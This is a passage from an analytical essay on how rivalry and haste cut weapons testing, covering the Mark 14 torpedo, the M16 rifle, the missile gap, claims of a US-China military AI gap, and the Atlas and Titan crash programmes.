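Lockwood, who had since taken command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, gathered his captains' reports, along with decoded Japanese messages that described early explosions. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, ordered the magnetic part of the exploder switched off on 24 June 1943. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie had worked on the exploder and now commanded submarines from Australia, outside Nimitz's authority. He kept using the magnetic part for about another six months, and wrote "We are licked" in his diary when he had to stop.

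### A firing pin that jammed

The Mark 6 also had a contact mechanism for direct hits, with a firing pin that moved across the torpedo's line of travel. When a torpedo struck a hull squarely, the sudden stop pressed the pin against its guides and could bend them, making the pin stick or miss the cap that set off the explosive. A similar mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the forces almost doubled. Newport had fitted a stronger spring after tests in the late 1930s, but later increases in speed cancelled out the improvement.

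Premature explosions had hidden this fault as well, since a torpedo that blew up 50 feet from a ship exploded before its firing pin could be tested. Proof came a month after Nimitz's order, on 24 July 1943, when the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a 19,000-ton tanker, the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, with her first six torpedoes. With no escort in sight, her captain, Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, moved to a textbook position 875 yards off the tanker's side and fired nine more, one at a time. None exploded. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where experts found nothing wrong with it. Within a month another submarine, *Haddock*, hit a tanker twice and then fired 11 more torpedoes at it, none of which exploded.

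Lockwood's officers began firing live torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff on 31 August. Two of the first three exploded. The officers took the dud apart, at some risk, and found the bent guides. They then used a crane to drop warheads full of sand onto steel plates from 90 feet, so that they hit at about 45 knots. In square impacts, 70 per cent of the exploders failed. Slanting impacts produced about half as many duds, so the square hits that captains tried for had been the most likely to fail.

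The workshop at Pearl Harbor made lighter parts from aluminium, which reduced the force on the guides. The bureau had meanwhile found the same fault by firing at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay. It combined the lighter pin with a stronger spring, and the first torpedoes with the new mechanism went to sea in September 1943. The torpedo also tended to circle back towards the submarine, a fault that was never fully cured.

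### Thrift, secrecy and disbelief

A torpedo cost about $10,000 in the 1930s, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy had set aside only $143,000 to develop the Mark 14. Ten live shots would have used up most of that, not counting the target. At one point the head of the Navy offered the bureau an old destroyer as a target, which the Navy was about to scrap. But he forbade live warheads, and the bureau would have had to pay to refloat the ship if it sank by mistake, so the bureau declined. By June 1942, submarines had fired 800 torpedoes, which cost about $8 million.

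Secrecy kept the Mark 6 exploder from the people most likely to notice its faults. The bureau feared that enemies would find countermeasures if they learned of it, so it issued the fleet a lookalike without the magnetic part and locked the real manual in a safe. It started training selected officers only in the summer of 1941. When Newport reported unexplained early explosions in 1939, the bureau sent a physicist. He and his assistants found four causes in about a week, and he reported that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests, but the corrections that followed were inadequate.

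Fear of rivals reduced the safety margin here, but through secrecy rather than the haste described in the race models. The bureau wanted to keep its magnetic exploder secret, although Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own before the war.

The station also had too much control over the evidence. From 1923 Newport had a monopoly on developing and producing the Navy's torpedoes, and no independent group checked its results. Congress created the operational test office sixty years later to provide such a check. Milford believes the monopoly cut Newport off from the rapid advances in engineering elsewhere and encouraged its staff to deny that anything was wrong.

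The bureau first responded to complaints by blaming the captains, some of whom lost their commands. It had some grounds for doubting them. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor itself reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Some captains claimed hits with over 60 per cent of their shots and others with under 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same waters. But a handful of live shots could have settled the argument, as they eventually did. Admiral William Blandy, the bureau's chief, later wrote to Newport that it could and should have done much of the work in peacetime, even with little money. He barred the Navy from adopting any torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

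Other navies' experience also counts against a simple link between rivalry and poor testing. German torpedoes had almost the same faults, and the German navy court-martialled four senior officers over them. Japan's torpedoes were reliable. Its admirals expected to face a larger American fleet and planned to wear it down with night torpedo attacks. The whole plan depended on torpedoes that worked, so fear of a stronger rival led Japan to test more, funding extensive live firing against real ships.

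The Mark 14's basic faults all dated from peacetime, but the war made some of its problems worse. Submariners wanted more explosive, and the extra weight made the torpedo run deeper. Torpedoes were also so scarce in 1942 that commanders did not like to use them for tests.

### A rifle with a new powder

The M16 began as the AR-15, which Eugene Stoner designed in the late 1950s for a small, fast bullet. The Army had just adopted the M14, a heavier rifle that was hard to control in automatic fire. The AR-15 did exceptionally well in its first trial against the M14, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968).

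When an M16 fires, hot gas from the barrel travels back through a tube and unlocks the bolt, which pulls out the empty cartridge case and pushes in the next round. The timing depends on how the powder burns. Time's *Defense Powder Pains* (1967) reports that Du Pont told the Army in 1964 that it could not mass-produce the original powder within the M16's specifications, and that Olin Mathieson then supplied most of the ammunition, using a different type called ball powder. Ball powder drove the bolt back sooner and faster, so the bolt pulled at the case while the case still gripped the walls of the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge. It also left more residue.

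The Army made this worse by not requiring chrome plating in the chamber. In Vietnam's heat and damp, the bare steel rusted and pitted, and brass cases expanded into the pits and stuck. Machine Design, drawing on C. J. Chivers's history *The Gun*, describes how the bottom of a spent case could tear away and leave the rest inside. A soldier then had to push the case out from the muzzle with a cleaning rod, and many had no rod. The rifle had a reputation for needing little care, and the Army sent it to Vietnam without enough cleaning kits or training.

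Even a modest increase in jams matters in a firefight. As an illustration, if a rifle jams once in every 1,000 rounds, a soldier who fires 200 rounds has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one jam. At five jams per 1,000 rounds, the chance is 63 per cent, so soldiers can't rely on the rifle even though it fires correctly 99.5 per cent of the time.

The evidence on how often M16s jammed is uneven. In May 1967 Representative James Howard read the House a letter from a Marine who claimed that almost all the Americans killed in the battle for Hill 881 had died because their rifles jammed. One Marine could not have known how each man died, so the letter is poor evidence of how many deaths jamming caused. On 28 August the Defense Department acknowledged a "serious increase in frequency of malfunctions", according to RallyPoint's *23 May this day in US military history*. Time described the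 jamming as less severe than some critics had claimed. It was still bad enough for the department to order changes to all its M16s, including about 135,000 in Vietnam.

### Haste or hostility

The Army's rush to get the M16 to Vietnam is the obvious explanation for the rifle's failures. American infantry faced enemies armed with the AK-47, a reliable automatic rifle. At the end of 1965, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, urgently asked for more M16s. Units received the rifles faster than the Army could supply cleaning equipment or instructors.

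Many who have studied the case blame the Army's own weapons experts instead. The firearms writer Christopher Bartocci attributes many of the problems to defiance, prejudice and negligence in the Ordnance Corps, the branch responsible for Army weapons. The journalist James Fallows similarly argued in a 1981 Atlantic article, which circulates as RallyPoint's *M-16 a bureaucratic horror story*, that the early M16 was a brilliant technical success until bureaucratic pressure turned it into a weapon that "betrayed its users". Kern (2006), in *The Influence of Organizational Culture on the Acquisition of the M16 Rifle*, also looks for the explanation inside the Army.

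The Ordnance Corps had a long record of resisting new rifles. The Army's review panel recalled that the Union Army tested the Spencer repeating rifle only after President Lincoln ordered it to. In the late 1920s an Army board recommended a smaller, faster cartridge than the standard one. The Ordnance Department objected to the cost and to making its existing weapons and machine tools obsolete, and in 1932 General Douglas MacArthur sided with the department. The AR-15 revived this argument, this time with a design from outside the Army's arsenals.

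The dates also count against haste as the main cause. The Army changed the powder in 1964, but the United States did not send large ground combat units to Vietnam until 1965, so urgent demand from the front cannot explain the change. Haste also does not explain why officials were slow to act on complaints about the ammunition. Hadzima, a veteran who reproduced part of the later congressional hearings, suggests that the reason was money. He says that ball powder was cheaper and that manufacturers could make it from surplus artillery powder. This need not conflict with Time's account of Du Pont's production problems, since the Army could have had both reasons. But Hadzima also says the rifle itself was not to blame, which is hard to accept given the rusting chambers.

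In *The M-16*, a 2021 thesis at the Army's staff college, Durham connects the two explanations by arguing that the Army's resistance to the rifle cut short its normal development. In 1963 the Army had made a one-time purchase of AR-15s for certain units while it waited for a more advanced weapon, so it had little reason to spend years perfecting the rifle. The war then made the AR-15 the standard rifle, and hundreds of thousands of men depended on a weapon that the Army had not finished developing.

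With more time, the Army might have fixed the M16's faults before soldiers had to fight with it, as it had with the earlier M1 Garand. The Garand also had serious faults. After adopting it in 1936, the Army made dozens of small changes over the next three years and completely redesigned its gas cylinder in 1939 and 1940, before American infantry had to use the rifle in combat.

### Letters to Congress

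The Army told soldiers in Vietnam that their rifles jammed because they did not clean them properly. It began fitting a new buffer, a part that slows the bolt, but Hadzima says the jams continued and the Army again blamed the soldiers. Many wrote home, and by the middle of 1967, Fallows recounts, enough parents had forwarded the letters to their representatives to attract the attention of the House Armed Services Committee. Culver, who used the rifle in Vietnam, still remembered "a callous disregard" for the men who carried it when he wrote *The Saga of the M16 in Vietnam (part 1)*, though he admits that bitterness may colour his story.

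The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee set up a subcommittee under Representative Richard Ichord on 3 May 1967. It held hearings from May to August and published its findings in October in the *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967). The subcommittee concluded that test data had not justified the change to ball powder. It also found that the Army had let Colt, the manufacturer, use the old powder in acceptance tests while most troops were firing the new one. Rifles could therefore pass without being tested with the ammunition they would use in combat. In its harshest judgment, reproduced in *The AR-15 … the M-16*, the subcommittee wrote that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

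The clearest cut to the safety margin in this case was in the acceptance tests. The Army kept the test but changed the ammunition, so the results no longer applied to the rifle in the field. Newport had made the same mistake with its buoyant test heads on the Mark 14.

The Army's chief of staff ordered the internal review in November 1967. The panel collected more than 3,500 documents and spent about three weeks in Hawaii and Vietnam in early 1968. The Army kept ball powder, adapted the rifle to it with the new buffer and a chrome-plated chamber, and sent out more cleaning equipment and instruction. With the new buffer, the M16 fired more rounds before its first failure than the M14 did, although it remained slightly more sensitive to its surroundings and to poor maintenance.

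### What the wars changed

The Navy had ten years between starting the Mark 14's design and first using it in combat. It had no rival's schedule to beat, yet the torpedo still had three serious faults, so time alone does not ensure that a weapon works. The faults emerged in combat because the Navy had avoided the necessary testing, and a longer wait would have achieved nothing without live shots. The M16 had done well in early trials, but the Army changed its ammunition shortly before fielding it in large numbers in a war. A pause of some months in 1965 might have revealed the problem if the Army had tested the rifle with the new powder.

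| Fault | Time in combat before a remedy | Who forced the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo ran too deep | 8 months, to August 1942 | Lockwood, through the net tests, and King |
| Magnetic exploder fired early | 18 months, to June 1943 | Submarine captains, Lockwood and Nimitz |
| Contact pin jammed | 21 months, to September 1943 | Daspit and Lockwood, through the cliff and drop tests |
| M16 jammed | About two years, from late 1965 | Soldiers and their families, then Congress |

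In both wars, the people who used the weapon forced the repair by going around the office responsible for it. Submariners had an admiral willing to run his own tests. Riflemen had no such ally and went through Congress, which took longer to arrange but produced a public report. Both groups could also see or hear the failures, such as a torpedo clanging against a hull or a cartridge case stuck in a chamber. Drone crews in Ukraine now send complaints straight to developers, which is much faster, but if software fails to recognise a vehicle, the operator may never learn that the vehicle was there.

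## From the missile gap to claims of a US-China military AI gap

American soldiers in Vietnam knew what an AK-47 could do because they faced it in combat. In a long peacetime rivalry, each side prepares for weapons the other has not built yet, so its sense of urgency depends on forecasts. If intelligence officers expect a rival to have 200 missiles by a certain summer, that summer becomes a deadline, and a test that would run past it starts to seem dispensable. In the late 1950s, the United States hurried to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Some American officials and analysts now warn of a gap with China in military AI.

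### Five hundred missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik six weeks later. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of documents and histories, American intelligence agencies were forecasting by the end of the year that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 of its own by 1961.

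The agencies had no solid evidence for the figure of 500. In a chapter reprinted in the collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier Air Force forecast of about 500 long-range Soviet bombers. The Air Force had based that forecast on its guess at how many bombers the Soviets would need to destroy their targets in America. When this "bomber gap" proved false, the Air Force kept the number and applied it to missiles.

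Evidence from Soviet test ranges soon cast doubt on the forecast of hundreds of missiles within a few years. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests. That August, Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, went to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. He brought his former assistant Thomas Lanphier, who now worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile. Lanphier insisted that the Soviets had carried out many more tests, because in his company's experience a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready for use. An intelligence committee looked for the additional tests and found none. Lanphier was right that six tests did not fit the forecast, but the error was in the forecast.

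By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of experts advising the CIA had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. In February 1960 the agencies issued a new estimate, the first to count missiles on launchers. The Air Force dissented because it expected faster growth after 1961.

| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers forecast by the Air Force | Launchers forecast by the agencies jointly |
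|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Even after this correction, the joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The agencies' forecasts then diverged further. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 200 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA expected 400 and the Air Force 700. These forecasts gave American planners a deadline. According to the *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviets could count on badly damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961 on the Air Force's figures, or by late 1961 on the CIA's.

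### Why the number stayed high

Forecasts of a large Soviet missile force gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, produced the lowest forecasts. These came closest to the truth, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the motive behind them looked obvious. An agency's interests are a good reason to check its evidence, but they don't show whether its estimates are too high or too low.

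The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake because he wanted the West to believe in a missile force he did not have. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In June, a CIA paper treated the claim as fact.

The gap was also useful to the Democrats in the 1960 presidential election. John F. Kennedy blamed it on President Eisenhower's administration, as a National Security Agency veteran recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. Newspapers were crediting the Soviets with hundreds of working launchers and the United States with none. Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap, since he had asked an aide to find out how the bomber gap arose and had seen what the U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane, could and could not find. But he could not explain this in public without revealing the U-2.

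This mattered more because nobody could count the Soviet launchers. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights. Analysts examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that the search had not covered the whole country.

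### What the satellites found

In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, according to the Office of the Historian.

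A rough calculation shows why partial coverage was enough. Suppose the Soviets had 200 launchers, the number the Air Force had forecast in 1960 for mid-1961. At eight launchers per complex, that makes 25 complexes. If the Soviets had scattered them at random, photographs of half the area would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of showing five or fewer. The Air Force could still argue that the complexes weren't scattered at random, but it then had to explain why most of them were in the areas hidden by cloud.

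The agencies also had a spy, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who told them in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. On 21 September they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and the Soviets had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. The agencies now forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, which proved correct.

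Threat inflation means claiming that a rival is stronger than the evidence supports. The 1957 forecast qualifies because the agencies gave a number instead of admitting they had no basis for one, though they had real cause for worry. The claims about monasteries are a clearer case, since no search could have disproved them. By the time satellite evidence settled the question, the United States had already started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear attack programmes.

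### Claims about a military AI gap

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, warned that China could overtake the United States as world leader in AI within ten years. Two years later, Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compared talk of an AI gap with the missile gap, but judged that China appeared to lead in military AI innovation. It reported that a senior Microsoft executive had borrowed the language of the missile gap. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies and benefit China. OpenAI would have had to obey those regulations, so Altman had an interest in the argument, much as Lanphier's company had an interest in warnings about Soviet missiles.

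Warnings multiplied after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build models close to the best American ones. In April 2025, CNAS's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025) argued that American leadership was "no longer guaranteed". That August, Brands (2025) wrote in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* that the United States led but that its position was perilous. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, went further, saying in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that Chinese breakthroughs had "erased our lead". His evidence was that DeepSeek's models matched what American ones could do some months earlier, which implies that the United States still had a small lead.

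Claims can also become stronger as others repeat them. In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the United States would risk losing its military and economic superiority if it did not lead in AI. Aleshin (2026) reported this for the Russian state outlet Vesti under a headline that the Pentagon had admitted China might overtake the United States.

Others see an American lead, or no race that anyone could win. Chinese academic writing is frank that China cannot currently close the overall gap in military AI, a researcher at Tsinghua University told Defense News for *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argued in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither country can achieve true dominance. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national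 intelligence, called panic over China's military edge misguided in the July/August 2026 issue, *Who Will Win The Next War?*

Warnings that America "could lose" are harder to check than the claim of a missile gap because they don't include a specific number or date, as that claim did. They also rarely specify whether the lead is in models, chips or weapons, and the evidence is different for each.

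### Models, chips and weapons

The gap between US and Chinese models is small. Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes "essentially technological parity" and puts Chinese models only a few months behind. One reason is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a better model's answers. Chinese military researchers do this too. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation helps China stay close behind, but it seems unlikely to put China ahead.

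The United States has a clearer advantage in computing power. A military needs chips to run AI for thousands of units as well as to train it, and American companies control much of the supply. In January 2026, the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but none had arrived by April, according to Scharre. Chinese military buyers have been asking for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, another American company, which suggests they would rather not depend on domestic ones.

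Neither side has put as much AI into the field as its announcements suggest. Steckler (2026) found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that American systems are mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These systems made air strikes on Iran in 2026 faster and more numerous, and Scharre thinks that campaign was probably the first significant use of large language models in battle. In June he expected China's military to have equally capable models within a few months. The Pentagon has done less well with drones. A 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems produced only hundreds, while a Chinese company dominates the world market for small drones.

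China is most likely to be ahead in drone swarms. One Taiwan-based analyst told Defense News that it may already have passed the United States there. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a single soldier supervising about 200 drones. In September 2025 Beijing paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. These displays show that the machines exist, but not how many there are or how well they would work under jamming.

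The best public evidence about China comes from its military's requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The buyers wanted software to find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites and help officers make decisions. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so the military was probably buying prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them. Treating the requests as a list of weapons China has would repeat the mistake of 1957, when analysts assumed the Soviets would have the missiles they might want.

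China's military seems to have its own trouble bringing in newcomers, although The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow". Of the 15 organisations that won the most Chinese military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, 11 were traditional state-owned enterprises or research institutions, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Many of the military's contract requests also excluded companies less than three years old.

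### A lead in models is not a lead in war

Suppose American companies are three months ahead, but the American military takes 24 months to get a new model into use by its units and the Chinese military takes 18. China would then field the same capability three months earlier, despite starting later. Outsiders don't know the real figures, which surely differ between a planning tool and a drone, but delays of this length would far outweigh any lead the companies have.

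Britain similarly developed the first aircraft carriers, then fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it gave responsibility for naval aircraft to the Royal Air Force. Scharre also cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle of land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. How armies used their weapons has usually decided such wars.

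People who think the real gap is in adoption often conclude that the Pentagon must move faster. Scharre calls for a "wartime approach" of rapid experimentation and change, and welcomes a new Pentagon board that can waive internal restrictions on AI, although he adds that speed alone won't be enough. In 2021 he had warned that belief in a race could lead armed forces to skip proper testing. His two positions are compatible if the board waives rules on data-sharing or paperwork rather than testing. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing. He warns that gutting that testing could slow adoption, because soldiers will not rely on systems they don't trust.

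### When the alarm is right

The missile gap is easy to cite against people who sound alarms, but doing so leaves out part of the Soviet missile build-up. The September 1961 estimate that lowered the count of Soviet ICBMs also confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. The feared ICBM build-up also happened, but later than forecast. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527 launchers, about three times the 500 missiles predicted in 1957, according to a declassified document published by The Black Vault.

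Low estimates can be just as careless as high ones. The head of naval intelligence, whose office estimated the Soviet missile count fairly accurately, had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. He had worked on the American bomb and could not imagine the Soviets building one.

Underestimating an enemy also kills people, and a defence minister who waits for certainty about a secretive rival may not get it until the rival attacks. The Pentagon took years to buy enough armoured vehicles to protect troops in Iraq and Afghanistan from roadside bombs. After the secretary of defense made them a priority in 2007, it fielded 10,000 in about 18 months. In the 39-day war with Iran in 2026, Iranian attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. Scharre argues that the United States had not prepared for large numbers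 of cheap drones and missiles.

This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but it supports some actions better than others. In the late 1950s the Air Force spread its bombers over more bases, which would have been sensible whether the Soviets had 50 missiles or 500. A government can also cancel a purchase if the threat turns out to be small. The argument is weaker for fielding a weapon without enough tests. If the rival is weak, the military has taken the risk for nothing, and if the rival is strong, the military may be going to war with a weapon that fails in combat, as the Mark 14 torpedo did.

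### What could settle the question now

The Corona satellites worked because missile launchers were large, stayed in one place and could be counted. Many Chinese AI models are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download and test them. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so satellites can find them, but satellite images don't show who is using the chips.

Military use is much harder to observe. A drone with good targeting software looks like one with bad software. Counting swarm trials may be the nearest parallel to the count of missile tests that led the CIA's panel to doubt the forecast in 1959. A force that plans to fight with drone swarms has to fly them outdoors repeatedly, with jamming and losses, and other countries can watch the flights and pick up some of the radio signals. Frequent large trials by ordinary units would be much stronger evidence of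 a Chinese lead than a television broadcast. Their absence would be weaker evidence against a lead, because engineers can do a lot of the early work in simulation.

A request for one prototype means little, but repeat orders in the thousands, followed by training courses and spare parts, would also suggest that Chinese units had adopted a system. These orders would not show outsiders how thoroughly the Chinese military had tested it. An American official would need to know this before claiming that China's haste justified cutting American tests.

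Probasco and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor public sources for signs that China has put particular systems into use. That may become harder because the requests they studied are no longer online.

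## Crash programmes for American missiles

The United States built missiles in response to mistaken forecasts of hundreds of Soviet missiles, and it put some on alert before it knew whether they would work. The rush began before the 1957 forecast. In August 1953 the United States learned of a Soviet hydrogen device, and intelligence reports suggested that the Soviets were ahead in long-range missiles. Neufeld (1990) recounts in *Ballistic Missiles*, an official history, that this persuaded Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's civilian head of research, that the threat mattered more than saving money. In May 1954 the Air Force gave top priority to Atlas, its intercontinental missile, and Brigadier General Bernard Schriever soon took charge of the work.

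### Everything at once

The Air Force normally tested a prototype before it ordered production aircraft. Schriever instead ran development and production at the same time, an approach called concurrency, and extended it to building the bases and training the crews. He defined it as "moving ahead with everything and everybody, altogether and all at once", as Spires quotes him in *Assured Access*, a history of American rocket launchers. His office also hired backup contractors for many subsystems, and in 1955 it started a complete second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed.

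Convair received the Atlas contract in January 1955. Three nuclear-armed Atlas missiles went on alert in California on 31 October 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009). Snark and Navaho, two cruise missiles that the Air Force had developed one step at a time, had fallen an average of five years behind schedule. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of concurrent development because Atlas used engines that Navaho's engineers had already nearly finished developing, according to a 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

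Schriever saved some of the time without cutting any tests. In 1955 he needed 38 approvals from the Air Force and the Pentagon, and a contract for a factory or test site took 251 days on average. A single committee then took over the decisions, and by 1958 the wait had fallen to 43 days, according to Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*. But some of the paperwork had been useful. Engineers agreed on design changes in meetings and often left no written record, so the Air Force lost track of what it was buying and what it would cost.

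### Faults found late

Under concurrency, a change to one component could also require changing the factory tooling, the missiles already built, the launch equipment and the training. Johnson describes contractors throwing away tooling and the Air Force rebuilding missile bases.

Missiles were also harder to test than aircraft, because each flight destroyed the missile. Ramo-Wooldridge, the company that oversaw the engineering for Schriever, calculated that a missile would need to succeed in 90 per cent of ideal test flights to have a 50 per cent chance of working in war. For a missile with five subsystems to reach 90 per cent, each subsystem could fail only about 2 per cent of the time, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, each subsystem would have to fly about 150 times without a failure. Johnson and Spires report that the actual missiles flew far fewer tests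 and failed much more often.

| Missile | Flight record |
|---|---|
| Atlas A, 1957–58 | 3 successes in 8 flights |
| Thor, 1957–58 | 6 complete successes in 18 flights |
| Atlas D, the first model on alert | 68 per cent successful, with 13 failures |
| Titan I, to January 1962 | 32 successes, 10 partial successes and 5 failures in 47 flights |

Early rockets often failed, whoever built them, so the effect of haste is easier to see by comparing two similar programmes. *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared two intermediate-range missiles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. Their engines came from the same manufacturer, and both had a faulty turbopump, the machine that feeds propellant into the engine. After losing two Jupiters, the Army postponed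 its flights, fixed the pumps and lost no more missiles to that fault. The Air Force kept flying because Schriever wanted data on guidance and nose cones quickly. In May 1958 it ordered better pumps for engines still in the factory, but made only limited changes to the engines it already had. It then lost a Thor and an Atlas. GAO thought that the Air Force could have avoided both losses without delaying its tests.

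Thor also began flying 16 months before engineers first fired a complete missile held down on a test stand. The Air Force had brought the flights forward by seven months, perhaps out of fear of the Soviets. But the test stands were also ten months late, partly because the Air Force and the contractor argued over who should pay for them.

Thors arrived at Cape Canaveral needing so many changes that it took an average of 137 days to get one ready, when the contractor had estimated 60. By the middle of 1958 the contractor had launched 16 missiles for $9.6 million, or about $600,000 each. It had planned to launch 47 for $6.5 million, or about $140,000 each. GAO did not judge whether Thor or Jupiter was the better programme overall, because it had not reviewed Jupiter in depth and the Air Force had refused to show it many records. But both services faced the same Soviet competition, and only the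 Air Force kept launching missiles with a pump it knew to be faulty.

### Missiles on alert

The Air Force accepted the Atlas missile for service in September 1959, under pressure from the supposed missile gap. The Air Force had finished the first operational launch site months before the missile's D model proved itself in tests, according to *The 6555th*, a history of an Air Force missile-testing unit.

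The Air Force told Congress that nearly 80 per cent of its missiles would work. In April 1960 Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, called this "optimistically inaccurate" and put the figure at 56 per cent. That October, Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, reported that it had had "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target. The command was also asking for many more B-52 bombers, which gave it a reason to be pessimistic about missiles. But Brigadier General Charles Terhune, who had been Schriever's technical director, also doubted that the missiles were a true deterrent. He wrote that aircrews find faults because they fly often and want to stay alive, whereas people tended to leave a missile alone so that it wouldn't blow up.

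The Air Force responded with Golden Ram, nine months of intensive training and better procedures. The San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Operational Readiness* says the programme ended in August 1961, after Schriever got the five successful launches in a row he had demanded, the last two by Air Force crews without Convair's help. The crews had made real progress, but the five successes were weak evidence that the missile was reliable. A missile that worked only 56 per cent of the time would succeed in all five launches in about one of every 18 sets of five, and the Air Force could keep trying until it got its run.

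Better training could not fix some faults. Crews had to load Atlas and Titan I with liquid oxygen just before launch, which was dangerous and took too long to meet the required reaction time of 15 minutes. Schriever's division recommended in March 1959 that later Titans use fuels that could stay in the tanks. The Air Force did not approve the change until November, and officials told GAO informally that the main obstacle was finding the money, about $163 million.

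Three explosions within a year at Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico, and another in May 1964 at Altus in Oklahoma, persuaded Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to retire the Atlas and Titan I missiles sooner. The 30 deployed Atlas Ds had served for five years, according to the National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM*. Titan I lasted only about three, from April 1962 to 1965. Haste does not explain every accident, since liquid fuels are dangerous in any missile. One accident with the later Titan II killed 53 people, according to Inkstick's *Faith as Small as a Titan*. In another in 1980, after the Titan II had been in service for 17 years, a leaking fuel tank exploded and threw a 750-ton silo door into the air.

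### What the rush bought

Even an unreliable missile can deter an enemy, who can't know which ones will fail. If each missile works 56 per cent of the time, two aimed at the same target give an 81 per cent chance that at least one works, and three give 91 per cent. The Air Force could therefore make up for poor reliability by buying more missiles, provided that they fail independently. If every missile has the same bad valve, or every crew follows the same faulty procedure, aiming a third missile at the target doesn't improve the odds.

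Spires calls Atlas and Titan I a remarkable achievement and credits them, along with Thor, with providing an effective first missile deterrent. The value of that deterrent is hard to judge. The United States could have waited longer for a better missile, because the missile gap did not exist and it still had its bombers, though Schriever could not have known this in 1955.

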